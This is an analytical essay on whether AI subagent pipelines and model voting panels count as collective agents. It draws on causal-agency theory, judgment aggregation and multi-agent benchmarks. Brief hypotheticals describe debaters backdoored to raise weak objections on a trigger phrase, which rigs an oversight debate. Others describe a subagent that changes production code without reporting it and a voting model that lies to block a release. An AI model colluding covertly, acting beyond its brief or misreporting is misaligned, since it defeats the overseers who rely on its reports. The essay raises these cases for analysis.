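*A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency* (Troquard, 2025) reports a less demanding view, on which shared agency requires a common goal but no shared intention, so the group need not be aware of its goal. Troquard's own logic defines group action in terms of assistance. One member assists another if it ensures that the other will succeed if it tries, and the other does try. A subagent that supplies the names the orchestrator needs could fit this pattern without knowing what the whole answer is for. Such conditions are fairly easy to meet, so meeting them is weak evidence about whether the pipeline would pursue its goal under different conditions.

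### Adaptation as a test of agency

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider. A firm, by contrast, would probably change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A test based only on actual behaviour could mistake the rock for an agent, because the rock stops the water as well as if someone had chosen its position.

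Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The mouse chooses a direction, but the ground is icy, so it slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If a researcher then changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, a mouse that knows of the change and wants the cheese will choose left instead.

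The researcher has changed a mechanism, which is the rule or probability that governs a variable, rather than the outcome of one trial. The mouse's way of choosing is also a mechanism, and the test is whether it responds when the other mechanisms change. The mouse must be able to learn about the change, perhaps over many trials. If the researcher secretly moves the cheese once, we can't conclude anything from the mouse's failure to adapt.

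Similar experiments can identify the goal. If the researcher makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to adjust to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues use this reasoning in a procedure for finding the decisions and goals in a system, and prove that it works under certain assumptions. One assumption is that every agent responds optimally to every change. Language models do not, so a process that fails to adapt may lack the goal or may have reasoned badly. Researchers need to test several different changes to distinguish these explanations.

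### When one agent can stand in for several

Jørgensen and colleagues extend this approach to groups. They test whether a simple model that treats the group as a single agent can replace a detailed one that contains every member. Unlike List, they judge agency by successful prediction and leave aside the group's internal workings.

The comparison requires a translation. The analyst decides which detailed variables each simple variable stands for, how their values translate (τ), and how interventions on mechanisms translate (ω). If V stands for the detailed variables, V* for the simple ones and y for an intervention, the requirement is

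P(τ(V) | y) = P(V* | ω(y))

Intervening in the detailed model and translating the result must give the same probabilities as translating the intervention and running the simple model. This must also hold when nobody intervenes. If the detailed model has several stable outcomes, the simple model must have the same ones. In a "strong" abstraction, each possible setting of the simple model's mechanisms can also be produced by some intervention on the members.

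### The actor and the critic

The clearest example is the actor-critic design from reinforcement learning. In a version with one decision, and with numbers chosen for illustration, the actor can push a door or wait. The door opens with probability 0.9 if the actor pushes and 0.2 if the actor waits. A reward follows with probability 0.8 if the door is open and 0.1 if it is closed.

The critic predicts the reward for each action. Its best prediction is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73 for pushing and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24 for waiting. The critic's only aim is to minimize the squared difference between prediction and reward, which it could do perfectly if no reward ever came. The actor's only aim is to take the action with the higher predicted reward, so it pushes. It would still push if the critic had predicted a high reward for pushing by mistake.

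The actor and critic together maximise the true reward, though neither does so alone. If the researcher changes the rewards or the door, the critic's scores change, and the actor uses them to choose whichever action now earns more.

| Change | Score for pushing | Score for waiting | Actor's choice | Choice of a single reward-maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.24 | Push | Push |
| Closed door now earns the likelier reward | 0.17 | 0.66 | Wait | Wait |
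| Pushing and waiting exchange their effects on the door | 0.24 | 0.73 | Wait | Wait |
| Someone swaps the critic's two scores | 0.24 | 0.73 | Wait | Push |

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the actor and the single agent make the same choice for every setting of the door and the rewards. Earlier work on AI incentives had trouble with this example because a plausible diagram that treated only the critic as an agent implied that the system was not trying to influence the state of the world or the reward, although it obviously was. Kenton and colleagues showed that the correct detailed diagram has two agents, and suggested a coarser one with a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues' proof explains why the single-agent diagram is also accurate.

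The last row of the table shows a limit of the result. The single-agent model has no critic, so the translation does not cover changes to the critic's scores. If someone swaps those scores, the actor waits and the prediction fails. The pair therefore counts as one agent when its environment changes, but not when someone tampers with what passes between its parts. An operator could redirect the pair through the critic.

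The actor and the critic form a collective agent even though their goals differ. Agents that share a goal completely can also fail to form one. In another example from the paper, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 1 point if both choose 0, 2 points if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. A single agent in charge of both choices would always pick 1 for both. But if two separate agents have settled on 0, neither gains by switching alone. The detailed model therefore has two stable outcomes and the simple model has only one, so the pair fails the test.

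It passes if each agent instead chooses assuming that the other will then give its best reply, in which case both choose 1. Subagents with the same instruction could also differ in how they expect each other to respond. If one lists directors by initials because it expects the other to, both may keep using this worse format even though each would prefer full names. Giving every process in a pipeline the same goal is therefore not enough to make them one agent, because how each expects the others to respond also matters.

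### Whether everything maximises something

Any behaviour maximises some utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a score. A rock, for example, maximises a function that gives every outcome the same score, since no alternative would score higher. If maximising a utility function were enough to make something an agent, every component and every group would be one. Jørgensen and colleagues accept this objection but reply that such a description yields no false predictions and no informative ones either. They therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose choices, given the same inputs, differ between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. Unlike the rock, the mouse meets this definition because it reverses direction when the cheese moves.

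This only partly answers the objection, because the condition requires the system to respond to something but does not require the response to serve a goal. Suppose a program sorts names alphabetically but reverses the order whenever the provider changes its prices. It responds to another mechanism, and it still maximises a function that gives every outcome the same score, so the definition counts it as a non-trivial agent with that empty goal. A researcher can avoid such results by naming an informative goal before the experiment and predicting which way the behaviour will change. In the mouse example, the researcher would predict that the mouse will go where the cheese is now more likely to be.

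### Models with frozen weights

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result, Proposition 16, that can rule out collective agency. It applies when a strong abstraction represents a group as a single decision-maker. Such a group is not a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold. First, every component has an independent mechanism, which means that its rule stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms. Second, the translation loses no information about the decision-maker's inputs, so different detailed inputs never become the same simple input.

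Because the abstraction is strong, some intervention on the detailed model produces each possible setting of the simple model's surroundings. The components keep their rules under all these interventions, so the same inputs give the same probabilities of each output. The same is true of the simple model, because translating from the detailed model loses no information about the inputs. The simple model's decision-maker therefore never changes its rule, so it is not a non-trivial agent, which would have to change its rule in response to some change in its surroundings.

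The condition on information prevents us from mistaking a fixed rule for adaptation. Suppose an orchestrator always accepts lists with source links and always rejects lists without them, but the simple model records only that a list arrived. If every list has links at first and later only half do, the acceptance rate falls from 100% to 50%. In the simple model, the orchestrator seems to have become stricter, although its rule has not changed.

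Kenton and colleagues hold that a policy learned through reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once training has ended, because it no longer adapts. They compare it to a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps operating as before, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, and likewise the policy's training process. The result appears to apply directly to language models, because their weights stay fixed in ordinary use.

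Unlike a thermostat, a language model adapts to what it reads. If the search tool starts to reject full names, a subagent can read the error message and search by initials instead. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because people usually adapt once informed, and note that words are enough to inform them, as they often are for a language model.

Jørgensen and colleagues do not discuss frozen weights, but their definitions imply that whether a pipeline of frozen models is a non-trivial agent depends on what the analyst counts as an input. Suppose first that the input is all the text a process reads. The weights and sampling settings then fix the probability of every output given that text, and a change to the search tool alters only the text. If the surrounding software is also fixed and the simple model keeps all of this text, Proposition 16 applies, so no pipeline of frozen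 models is a non-trivial agent, however many models it contains.

If only the user's request counts as input, the verdict can change. The same request leads to different searches once the tool changes, so the subagent's policy appears to adapt. Because the simple model merges many different texts into one input, Proposition 16 no longer applies and only an experiment can settle the question. This coarser description is the fairer comparison with a person, whose rule for responding might look just as fixed if everything they had ever heard counted as input.

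Frozen weights are therefore poor evidence that a pipeline has no goal of its own. In their appendix on language-model agents, Jørgensen and colleagues propose that results like Proposition 16 could help show that opponents in a debate are not secretly pursuing a shared aim. But suppose both debaters learned in training to raise only weak objections whenever a certain phrase appears. If the whole transcript counts as their input, their rules never change, so the proposition rules out a non-trivial collective agent even though the debate the judge hears is rigged.

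### Applying the test to language-model agents

The appendix proposes the same framework for models that influence one another through messages, shared memory or a shared environment, and suggests combining it with existing measures of how strongly a single model pursues a goal. It reports no experiments on language models. One obstacle is that the framework describes agents only after their policies have settled into a stable combination, whereas processes in a pipeline may still be changing their approach when the job ends.

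Jørgensen and colleagues suggest treating each complete policy of a reinforcement learning system as one move in a larger game. For a pipeline, an analyst could similarly treat a model with its prompt as one move and compare how different combinations perform. The framework also allows agents that are only approximately rational. This suits language models, but the more error the analyst tolerates, the more easily a group counts as an agent.

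An experiment on the board-member job would first need a stated goal, such as finding as many correct names as possible before a deadline. The researcher could then slow down subagent A's searches and make sure the processes can read about the slowdown. A single agent with that goal would move companies from A to B. If A and B were separate agents, each with the goal of finishing only its own half, the companies would stay where they were, and A's list would be incomplete while B finished early. If the companies do move, the researcher still has to find out whether the subagents arranged it together or the orchestrator did it alone.

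## An orchestrator with isolated subagents

Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor can hand parts of a job to subagents. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the design common to these assistants and measures how well different models use it. The orchestrator decides whether, when and how to divide the task, and starts subagents with a special tool. Each subagent has its own context window, a specialised prompt and a short list of permitted tools, and returns only its result. In the *MS-Eval* test software, each subagent also has a separate workspace, must keep its report short, and cannot declare the whole job finished.

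The orchestrator in this design keeps the ordinary tools, so it can also do the work itself. *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) removes those tools. Its orchestrator cannot run a command or open a web page, and can only delegate a subtask or finish with an answer. To delegate, it specifies an instruction, a selection of context, a set of tools and a model. The new subagent sees only the instruction and the context. It returns a summary, any files or references it produced and, if it failed, the error messages.

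Anthropic found that the instruction, or brief, needs an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task. When the orchestrator in Anthropic's research system wrote only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others both worked on 2025 supply chains. In that version of the system, the orchestrator could not steer running subagents and the subagents could not coordinate with each other, so such a mistake could not be corrected midway.

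### One job and its channels

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant why a shop's website sometimes charges customers twice. The orchestrator starts three subagents, A, B and C. A reads the payment code and reports that the site resends a payment if it gets no reply within ten seconds. B searches the server's logs and reports that every double charge followed a slow reply. C reads the payment company's documentation and reports that the company ignores a repeated request if both copies carry the same reference number. The orchestrator combines the three reports and advises the developer to attach a reference number to each payment.

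Real software connects these processes through more than the three briefs and three reports shown on a diagram. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source assistant whose subagents start with an empty message history but share much of the program around them. They all use one tool registry, which lists the tools and carries out the calls. OpenDev restricts a subagent by leaving tools off the list it sees, without giving it a separate registry. Subagents also receive the components that manage the user's permissions and undo changes to files. If the double-charge job ran on similar software and some subagents could write files, the channels would include the following.

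| Channel | What could pass through it |
|---|---|
| Brief | The orchestrator tells A which folder to read |
| Report | B tells the orchestrator that double charges follow slow replies |
| Tool results | C reads a page that the payment company wrote |
| Project files | B leaves a test file in the payment folder, and A reads it |
| Scratch files | A subagent saves a long text and returns only its location |
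| Tool registry | The developer connects a new search tool, and several processes can then use it |
| Permissions | The developer permanently allows a command for B, and C can then run it without asking |
| Undo record | Undoing B's changes alters a file that A is reading |

Bui also closed the to-do list channel by removing subagents' access to the list. Early subagents had the same tools as the orchestrator, and the two conflicted when both updated the list at once. Ding and colleagues' separate workspaces close the project-file channel, but some of their subagents can edit outside services such as Google Calendar, and another subagent may later read what they wrote there.

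### Nested boundaries

If briefs and reports were the only links between the processes, B's Markov blanket would consist of its brief, its report, its log searches and their results. That blanket would lie inside the one around the whole pipeline. As in the board-member job, every level has a blanket, so the criterion does not single out one level as the agent.

The orchestrator's blanket depends on its tools. In AOrchestra it consists of the user's request, the briefs, everything the subagents return, and the answer. Someone who knows all of these learns nothing more about the orchestrator from the web pages the subagents read. The subagents play roughly the role of an animal's senses and limbs. Ding and colleagues' orchestrator can open a page itself, so its blanket also includes any page it opens.

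Each side channel breaks a boundary that contains only briefs and reports. B's test file causes infiltration into A unless the analyst counts the file as part of A's boundary. The tool registry belongs to every subagent's boundary, because a change there can affect all of them at once. These conclusions follow from the design. A researcher could measure how much actually passes through the file by changing only its content and comparing A's transcripts over repeated runs.

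Errors can leave a subagent even when its boundary is complete. Ding and colleagues tested eight models on 166 work tasks, such as managing courses and analysing company data, with and without the option to delegate. In 124 of the 1,328 comparisons, the model succeeded alone but failed when it could delegate. More than half of these failures came from faulty or unchecked work that spread through the chain of delegation. Closing the side channels would not stop an error in a subagent's report, because the report reaches the orchestrator through the proper channel, so someone or something has to check it.

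### How much each part predicts about itself

The information measures, unlike the blanket criterion, can rank the levels. Suppose, for example, that each brief sends its subagent to one of four equally likely places in its own area, which takes 2 bits to specify. Each place contains 10 bits of unpredictable material. The subagent reports only whether the place contains a cause of the double charges, which takes 1 bit because the odds are even. The time step begins just before the briefs go out, when the orchestrator has its plan and the subagents' contexts are empty. It ends when the reports are in, and the subagents' final state includes their transcripts.

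| Unit | A* (bits) | nC (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One subagent | 0 | 12 |
| Orchestrator | 6 | 3 |
| Orchestrator and all three subagents | 6 | 30 |

A subagent looks least like an individual because it starts empty and everything it later contains comes from outside. The orchestrator looks most like one. Adding the subagents to it leaves A* at 6 bits and raises nC from 3 to 30, so Krakauer and colleagues' method of enlarging a system would stop at the orchestrator. The orchestrator's nC is lower because the subagents' short reports leave out most of what they read. If the subagents returned everything, the orchestrator's nC would also be 30, and the measures would not favor it over the whole system.

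The brief probably has a large influence on what a subagent does, since Anthropic found that small changes to the orchestrator can unpredictably change how subagents behave. The bit count does not reflect this. Only 2 of the 12 bits come from the brief, although the brief determined where the other 10 would come from, and non-closure adds the two amounts together. To separate them, a researcher would have to vary the brief while keeping the material fixed, then vary the material while keeping the brief fixed.

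A shorter time step makes the subagent look more independent. Once it has read its brief and the first 10 bits of material, all 12 bits are in its own context. If it then reads another 10 bits, its A* for that step is 12 and its nC is 10, so the orchestrator's instruction now counts as the subagent's own information. But the orchestrator still has the plan, and the material is still in its source. Everything in the subagent's context could therefore be predicted from the environment, and A, which assigns shared information to the environment first, is 0. Random choices by the model would raise A somewhat. Real figures would require records of many runs with varied briefs.

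### One controller with instruments

In the double-charge job, only the orchestrator needs to read the developer's question. Subagent A could describe the payment code correctly without being told that anyone had paid twice. If one process has the goal, receives all the findings and decides every next step, it is doubtful that the pipeline has a goal of its own.

List and Pettit draw on the theory of group judgment, in which a rule is a dictatorship if it always makes one member's view the group's view. The group is then as consistent as its dictator, but it has no view that the dictator lacks, so it is not an additional agent. By this reasoning, the orchestrator in a pipeline like AOrchestra is an agent that uses the subagents as instruments, and the pipeline as a whole is not a group agent.

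These instruments are unusual because each may also be an agent, at least until it reports. The double-charge job could therefore involve four agents without a fifth at the level of the whole, much as an employer and three hired researchers are four people. The orchestrator's dependence on its instruments does not make them a group. Without them, AOrchestra's orchestrator could only give an answer, but a person who can act only through a machine depends on it just as much, and we would not call the two a group.

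An orchestrator may also have less control than it was designed to have. Suppose B has write access and changes the ten-second limit without reporting it to the orchestrator. The pipeline has now altered the website in a way the orchestrator's plan did not include, so a prediction based on that plan would be wrong. Evidence of a group goal would require something more, such as the other subagents restoring B's change after someone reverses it.

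Some orchestrators, however, hardly use their subagents. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes "pseudo-orchestration", in which a nominal orchestrator does most of the reasoning itself and never really divides the task. In 559 of Ding and colleagues' 1,328 comparisons, the orchestrator could have started subagents but worked alone. The same software can therefore contain one agent during one job and several during the next.

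Better results would not show that the whole is an agent either. When Ding and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash an ideal division of labour for each task, it succeeded about as often with subagents as without them. Their efficiency and cost scores imply that using subagents reduced the number of sequential steps by about 13% but slightly more than tripled the cost. Anthropic found a much larger benefit in 2025, when Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on its internal research test. But Anthropic thinks such systems work mainly because they process more text. In a separate test of web browsing, the amount of text processed explained 80% of the variation in performance. Subagents could provide this extra capacity simply by being good instruments, without the system being a group agent.

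Jørgensen and colleagues' test can give a different result from List and Pettit's theory. If B's log searches became very slow, a single agent would move some of B's work to A or C during the round. Anthropic's 2025 system could not do this, but its orchestrator could divide the work differently before the next round. A single-agent model would therefore fail within a round but might succeed across rounds. If it succeeded across rounds, the pipeline could count as a collective agent under this test even though one member made all the adjustments.

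### Where a task comes apart

Some tasks are much easier to divide than others. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) represents a task as a graph of steps, each consisting of an observation and an action. A later step depends on an earlier one if deleting the earlier step from the history would lower the expected result by more than a chosen threshold. A bridge edge is a dependency whose removal splits the graph into two unconnected parts.

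Suppose an agent spends three steps reading the payment code and three steps testing the website. The tests depend only on the ten-second limit found in step 3, so the link from step 3 to step 4 is a bridge. A model process rereads its whole history at every step, so if each step adds one unit of text, a single agent rereads 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 units. If one agent reads the code and another runs the tests, each rereads 3 units of its own history. The testing agent also rereads the unit from step 3 at each of its three steps, which brings the total to 9. Yuan and colleagues prove that splitting the work at a bridge never increases the total amount reread, provided the whole graph is known in advance.

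In practice, the orchestrator has to predict where the bridges will be. Yuan and colleagues' method, SAIGE, starts a subagent only at a predicted bridge and lets each agent retrieve earlier results when it needs them. They compared it with a single agent and with three existing methods (TDAG, DynTaskMAS and Graph-of-Agents), allowing at most four agents. These are the scores with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

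| Benchmark | Single agent | TDAG | DynTaskMAS | Graph-of-Agents | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 76.71 | 71.49 | 68.27 | 67.47 | 75.50 |
| NL2Repo (writing whole code libraries) | 48.74 | 47.37 | 44.15 | 41.04 | 49.23 |
| Deep Research Bench II (research reports) | 51.49 | 54.43 | 53.44 | 48.40 | 55.23 |
| AgentIF-OneDay (everyday tasks) | 53.57 | 59.94 | 65.85 | 52.67 | 71.80 |

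On the first two benchmarks, all the existing methods did worse than a single agent, while SAIGE roughly matched the single agent. SAIGE did best on the research and everyday tasks. The results were similar with a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna. SAIGE scored slightly below the single agent on code and 2.92 and 12.11 points above it on the other two benchmarks.

Raising the limit on agents from two to four improved SAIGE's score on the everyday tasks from 62.46 to 71.80, but raising it to six lowered the score to 64.02. These tasks had 2.82 bridges on average, which would divide a task into nearly four parts. Letting subagents start their own subagents also lowered the score.

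Yuan and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that steps in coding tasks depend on many earlier steps, whereas the parts of research and everyday tasks have few links between them. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the scores. They judged the dependencies afterwards from the meaning of the steps, and they show the full pattern for only one command-line task and one everyday task. Research and coding also differ in many other ways.

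A bridge resembles a Markov blanket in one respect. If the graph contains every dependency, the step that sends information across the bridge, step 3, separates the two sides and is a blanket of a single variable. Someone who knows everything in step 3 then learns nothing more about the tests from the rest of the code reading.

However, a link in Yuan and colleagues' graph means that an earlier step is useful, whereas a blanket concerns any information. If an informal brief leads to an informal report that is just as good, information has passed, but the graph shows no link. Repetition also hides dependencies. If two steps both state the ten-second limit, deleting either one alone does no harm, so the graph shows no dependency on either, even though the tests need one of them. The graph also leaves out common causes, such as a faulty page that two subagents both read.

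The ordinary pattern of delegation may not contain a bridge. The orchestrator's plan leads to the briefs for A and B, and their reports lead to its answer. These links form a loop, so cutting any one of them leaves everything connected, and none of them is a bridge. The reports would be bridges only if A and B did not need the plan. A and B each have a blanket in either case, so a bridge helps in deciding where to divide a task but does not show where one agent ends and another begins.

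Good boundaries can even contribute to failure. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, agents had to build the video game *Doom* for a simulated processor. The agent that configured the build needed to know the simulator's memory layout, but the division of the task left out this dependency. That agent kept changing settings that were not causing the problem, while the testing agent kept rebuilding the game and waiting for a working version. Both could have had perfect blankets and still failed, because the necessary information never crossed the boundary.

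### Two interventions

Suppose the developer replaces only the model behind B, the subagent that searches the logs. If the blanket around B is complete, the change can reach the other processes only through it. A researcher can test this by running the new model but giving the orchestrator B's old report. If A or the orchestrator still behaves differently, beyond the usual random variation, there is a side channel. The information measures lead to a similar prediction. If the new model reads different log entries but reports the same yes or no, the orchestrator's A* and nC stay the same, and only the values for B and the whole pipeline can change.

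If the subagents are instruments, the orchestrator should respond to a worse B by writing a more detailed brief or giving the work to another subagent. AOrchestra makes this easy because its orchestrator chooses a model for every subtask. Ruan and colleagues used another model to revise the orchestrator's instructions after earlier runs. This raised accuracy on GAIA, a test of general assistants, by 3.03% and reduced the average cost by 18.5%. But a group agent could also survive replacing a member, as a company survives a change of staff. Replacing B's model therefore cannot show whether the goal belongs to the orchestrator or to the group.

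Removing the orchestrator is more informative. Suppose someone stops it just after it sends the briefs, while the harness keeps the subagents running. In Anthropic's 2025 design, the orchestrator would only have been waiting, so the subagents' boundaries, A* and nC should stay the same until their reports are due. But the whole pipeline would never produce an answer. No subagent could take over and combine the findings, because the subagents cannot coordinate and none has the others' results. In a group agent that did not depend on its orchestrator, a subagent might be able to do this. Here, the pursuit of the developer's goal would end with the orchestrator, as we would expect if the subagents were its instruments.

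The surrounding software can obscure this result. Anthropic's system saves regular checkpoints so that work can resume after an error, and a researcher would have to turn this off to see what the subagents do without an orchestrator. Zhu and colleagues' SemaClaw is a harder case. A model draws up a graph of tasks, and an ordinary scheduling program then carries it out. If someone removes the model once the graph exists, the remaining tasks can still run, so the goal may seem to have survived. To test whether it has, the researcher could arrange for A to discover that the double charges came from a test account and that no customer had lost money. An agent with the developer's goal would cancel the remaining work, but a scheduler that only follows the graph would start the next task.

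## A panel of models that votes

No member of a voting panel holds the goal and makes every decision itself, as an orchestrator can. Suppose a software company has three model processes, A, B and C, vote on whether to release a change to its program to customers. Each reads the change and its tests in its own context window and sees nothing the others write. The company's rule is to release the change only if it is correct (p) and the tests cover it (q). A small program collects and counts the votes.

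| | Correct (p)? | Tests cover it (q)? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member applies the rule correctly, yet a majority accepts that the change is correct, a majority accepts that the tests cover it, and a majority votes against release. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified this pattern in courts. On a panel of three judges, a majority can find that a contract existed and a majority can find that the defendant broke it, while a majority holds that the defendant is not liable. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) calls the general problem the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that reasons from shared considerations. *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (2010) describes a case similar to the software panel, in which a committee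 will deploy a network protocol only if it is both secure and scalable.

How often the conflict occurs depends on how independent the models are. Suppose each of the three models accepts p with probability 0.8 and q with probability 0.8, all independently. The conflict requires one model that accepts both, one that accepts only p and one that accepts only q, in any order. The probability is 6 × 0.64 × 0.16 × 0.16, or about 0.098, roughly one change in ten. If the three models always give the same answers, the conflict never occurs.

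### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

If the company counts only the votes on release (conclusion voting), it blocks the change. If it counts the votes on p and q separately and applies the rule to the results (premise voting), it releases the change. When the rule requires both premises, premise voting never blocks a change that conclusion voting would release, because a majority that accepts both p and q is also a majority for each. A company that wants to use the panel as a safety check therefore has a reason to prefer conclusion voting.

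But conclusion voting produces no collective judgment on the premises. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) accepts that a conclusion alone may be enough in law but considers it unacceptable for judgment problems in general. A developer whose change the panel has blocked could not tell from the verdict whether to repair the code or write more tests.

Premise voting has a different weakness. If B's main goal is to stop the release, it can falsely vote that the change is incorrect. Then p loses its majority, and the panel blocks the change. Under conclusion voting, a false vote would not help B stop the release, since its true vote is already against it.

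### The impossibility result

One might hope for a cleverer way of counting. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, prove that none can meet a short list of demands. They assume at least two members and a set of propositions that includes p, q, "p and q" and the denial of "p and q". Each member's judgments are complete (for every proposition, the member accepts it or its denial), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the member also accepts whatever follows). The group's judgments should have the same three properties, and the method of counting should satisfy three conditions:

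- Universal domain: the method works for every possible combination of such members' judgments.
- Anonymity: swapping the members' judgments among them makes no difference to the result.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The proof for three members uses the votes in the table. Anonymity and systematicity imply that whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on how many members support it. Here p, q and the denial of "p and q" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because p and q together imply "p and q". If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "p and q", which implies p, but it has not accepted p. Adding pairs of members, one who accepts both premises and one who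 rejects both, extends the proof to every larger odd number. With an even number of members, "p and q" and its denial can have equally many supporters, in which case the group must accept both or neither.

A panel can avoid inconsistency only by giving something up. Premise voting gives up systematicity, because it treats the vote on release differently from the votes on p and q. Letting one member decide gives up anonymity and gives the panel the same structure as an orchestrator with advisers. The company could also require a supermajority. List and Pettit report that the group stays consistent if a proposition needs the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the members, where k is the number of propositions. With three propositions and three models, that means unanimity. The panel in the table would then reach no verdict on any proposition, which is acceptable only if the company blocks every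 change that lacks a clear yes.

The remaining way to avoid the dilemma is to restrict which combinations of views occur, and this is perhaps the most likely way for models of the same family. Suppose the three models differ only in strictness. The strictest rejects both premises, the middle one accepts only p, and the most lenient accepts both. More generally, majority voting gives consistent results if an odd number of members can be lined up so that, for each proposition, all its supporters are on one side of all its opponents. The panel then always agrees with the member in the middle, which removes the dilemma but also means that the panel has no opinions beyond those of its members.

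### Whether the panel has views of its own

Suppose the company adds a third premise, that the change is easy to undo. A doubts only the tests, B only the correctness, and C only the new premise. Each premise gets two of three votes, so premise voting releases the change, although all three members would have blocked it. Pettit uses an example with the same votes, in which workers decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment.

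Pettit takes such cases as a reason to count the group as a thinking subject in addition to its members. If a group's view were just the majority view of its members, counting the group would be arbitrary, because every subset with a majority view would have an equal claim to be counted. In the panel, the three pairs would count as well as the trio. A group that overrules its members to keep its own judgments consistent, which Pettit says "collectivizes reason", is different because it can hold a view that none of its members holds.

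In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, List makes a related distinction between aggregate and corporate attitudes. An aggregate attitude is a summary, such as the result of an opinion poll, and need not be consistent. A corporate attitude belongs to a group that is itself an agent, and it guides what the group does. List suggests that the results of premise voting may be better understood as potential corporate attitudes. *Group agency and supervenience*, by List and Pettit, explains that the members' views still determine the group's view, but working out the group's view requires knowing the members' views on many propositions, so knowing only that all three models oppose the release is not enough to predict the panel's decision.

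In the software panel, the repair is a line of code that releases a change if p and q both have majorities. One could object to calling the panel an agent because an observer with the votes and the rule can calculate the verdict without mentioning a group mind. List and Pettit would accept the calculation, since they hold that group agency is nothing mysterious. It is better to ask whether the panel does enough of what an agent does, and Pettit's standard for this is demanding. An agent must keep its judgments consistent over time, and he argues that any group with a purpose comes under pressure to do so because its past decisions bear on new ones.

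Suppose that on Monday A and B vote that every change to the payment code needs a refund test, which becomes the panel's ruling. On Wednesday A and C find that a particular change affects the payment code. On Friday B and C vote that this change needs no refund test. The panel has now contradicted itself, although none of its members has. If the company starts all three models with empty context windows each day and keeps no record, nothing in the panel can detect the conflict. Premise voting repairs only the conflicts that the programmer foresaw. By Pettit's standard, such a panel may form a judgment of its own on a single change, but it lacks the constancy he expects of a subject. With a record of past rulings and a procedure for applying or revising them, the panel would have a much better claim to being a subject.

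### Five countries that vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues apply their test of collective agency to voting groups, with changes to the members' preferences as the interventions. Their simulation has five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, between 99 and 412 in each. Every country votes on its own level of pollution, q. A citizen's utility is

U = aq − bq² − dQ²

where Q is the pollution of all five countries together. The numbers a, b and d differ between citizens. A citizen therefore benefits from some domestic pollution, with diminishing returns, and suffers from the world total. The interventions lower a by different amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a campaign might.

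The simple model replaces all the citizens of a country by one agent with a utility of the same form, with numbers A, B and D. If each country does the best it can given what the others do, its pollution is

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q

The hard part is working out how a change to hundreds of citizens changes one country's numbers. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 sampled interventions to do this, and tested it on 500 others. The baseline ignores the intervention and always predicts the original outcome.

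They compared three voting mechanisms. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism (VCG), citizens report their utilities, and the country chooses the pollution level with the highest total utility. Payments between citizens make honest reporting the best strategy, which removes the kind of incentive B had to lie. Under median voting, the country adopts the middle of its citizens' preferred levels. Under a random dictator, the country follows the preferences of one citizen chosen at random.

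| Mechanism | Error of one-agent model | Error of baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The VCG result is mainly a check on the method. Adding up the citizens' utilities gives another utility of the same form, in which A is the sum of the a's, and likewise for B and D. A country under VCG is therefore exactly one agent by construction, and the remaining error comes from fitting the network. Median voting has no such guarantee, so its 88.6% is better evidence that a vote can make many people predictable as a single agent. However, the evidence covers only a narrow range of changes. The interventions never changed b or d, and the fitting procedure assumed that the interventions left the ratio D/B unchanged, which Jørgensen and colleagues know to be true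 only for VCG.

Under the random dictator mechanism, the country follows a single citizen's utility after each draw, so it behaves exactly like one agent, although a different draw gives a different agent. The mechanism's result therefore doesn't prove that lotteries prevent collective agency. The network is given the intervention but not the lottery's winner, so it makes one prediction for outcomes that vary widely with the draw. That is why even the baseline's error is almost four times as large as under the other mechanisms.

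It does not explain why the one-agent model did worse than the baseline. The network could have matched the baseline by outputting the same suitable numbers for every intervention, so the extra 9.3% must come from the fitting. Jørgensen and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of learning the translation. They also had to replace their usual estimate of D/B, which the lottery would have biased, with an average over citizens. In a fairer test, the network would receive the dictators' identities as input or predict the spread of outcomes.

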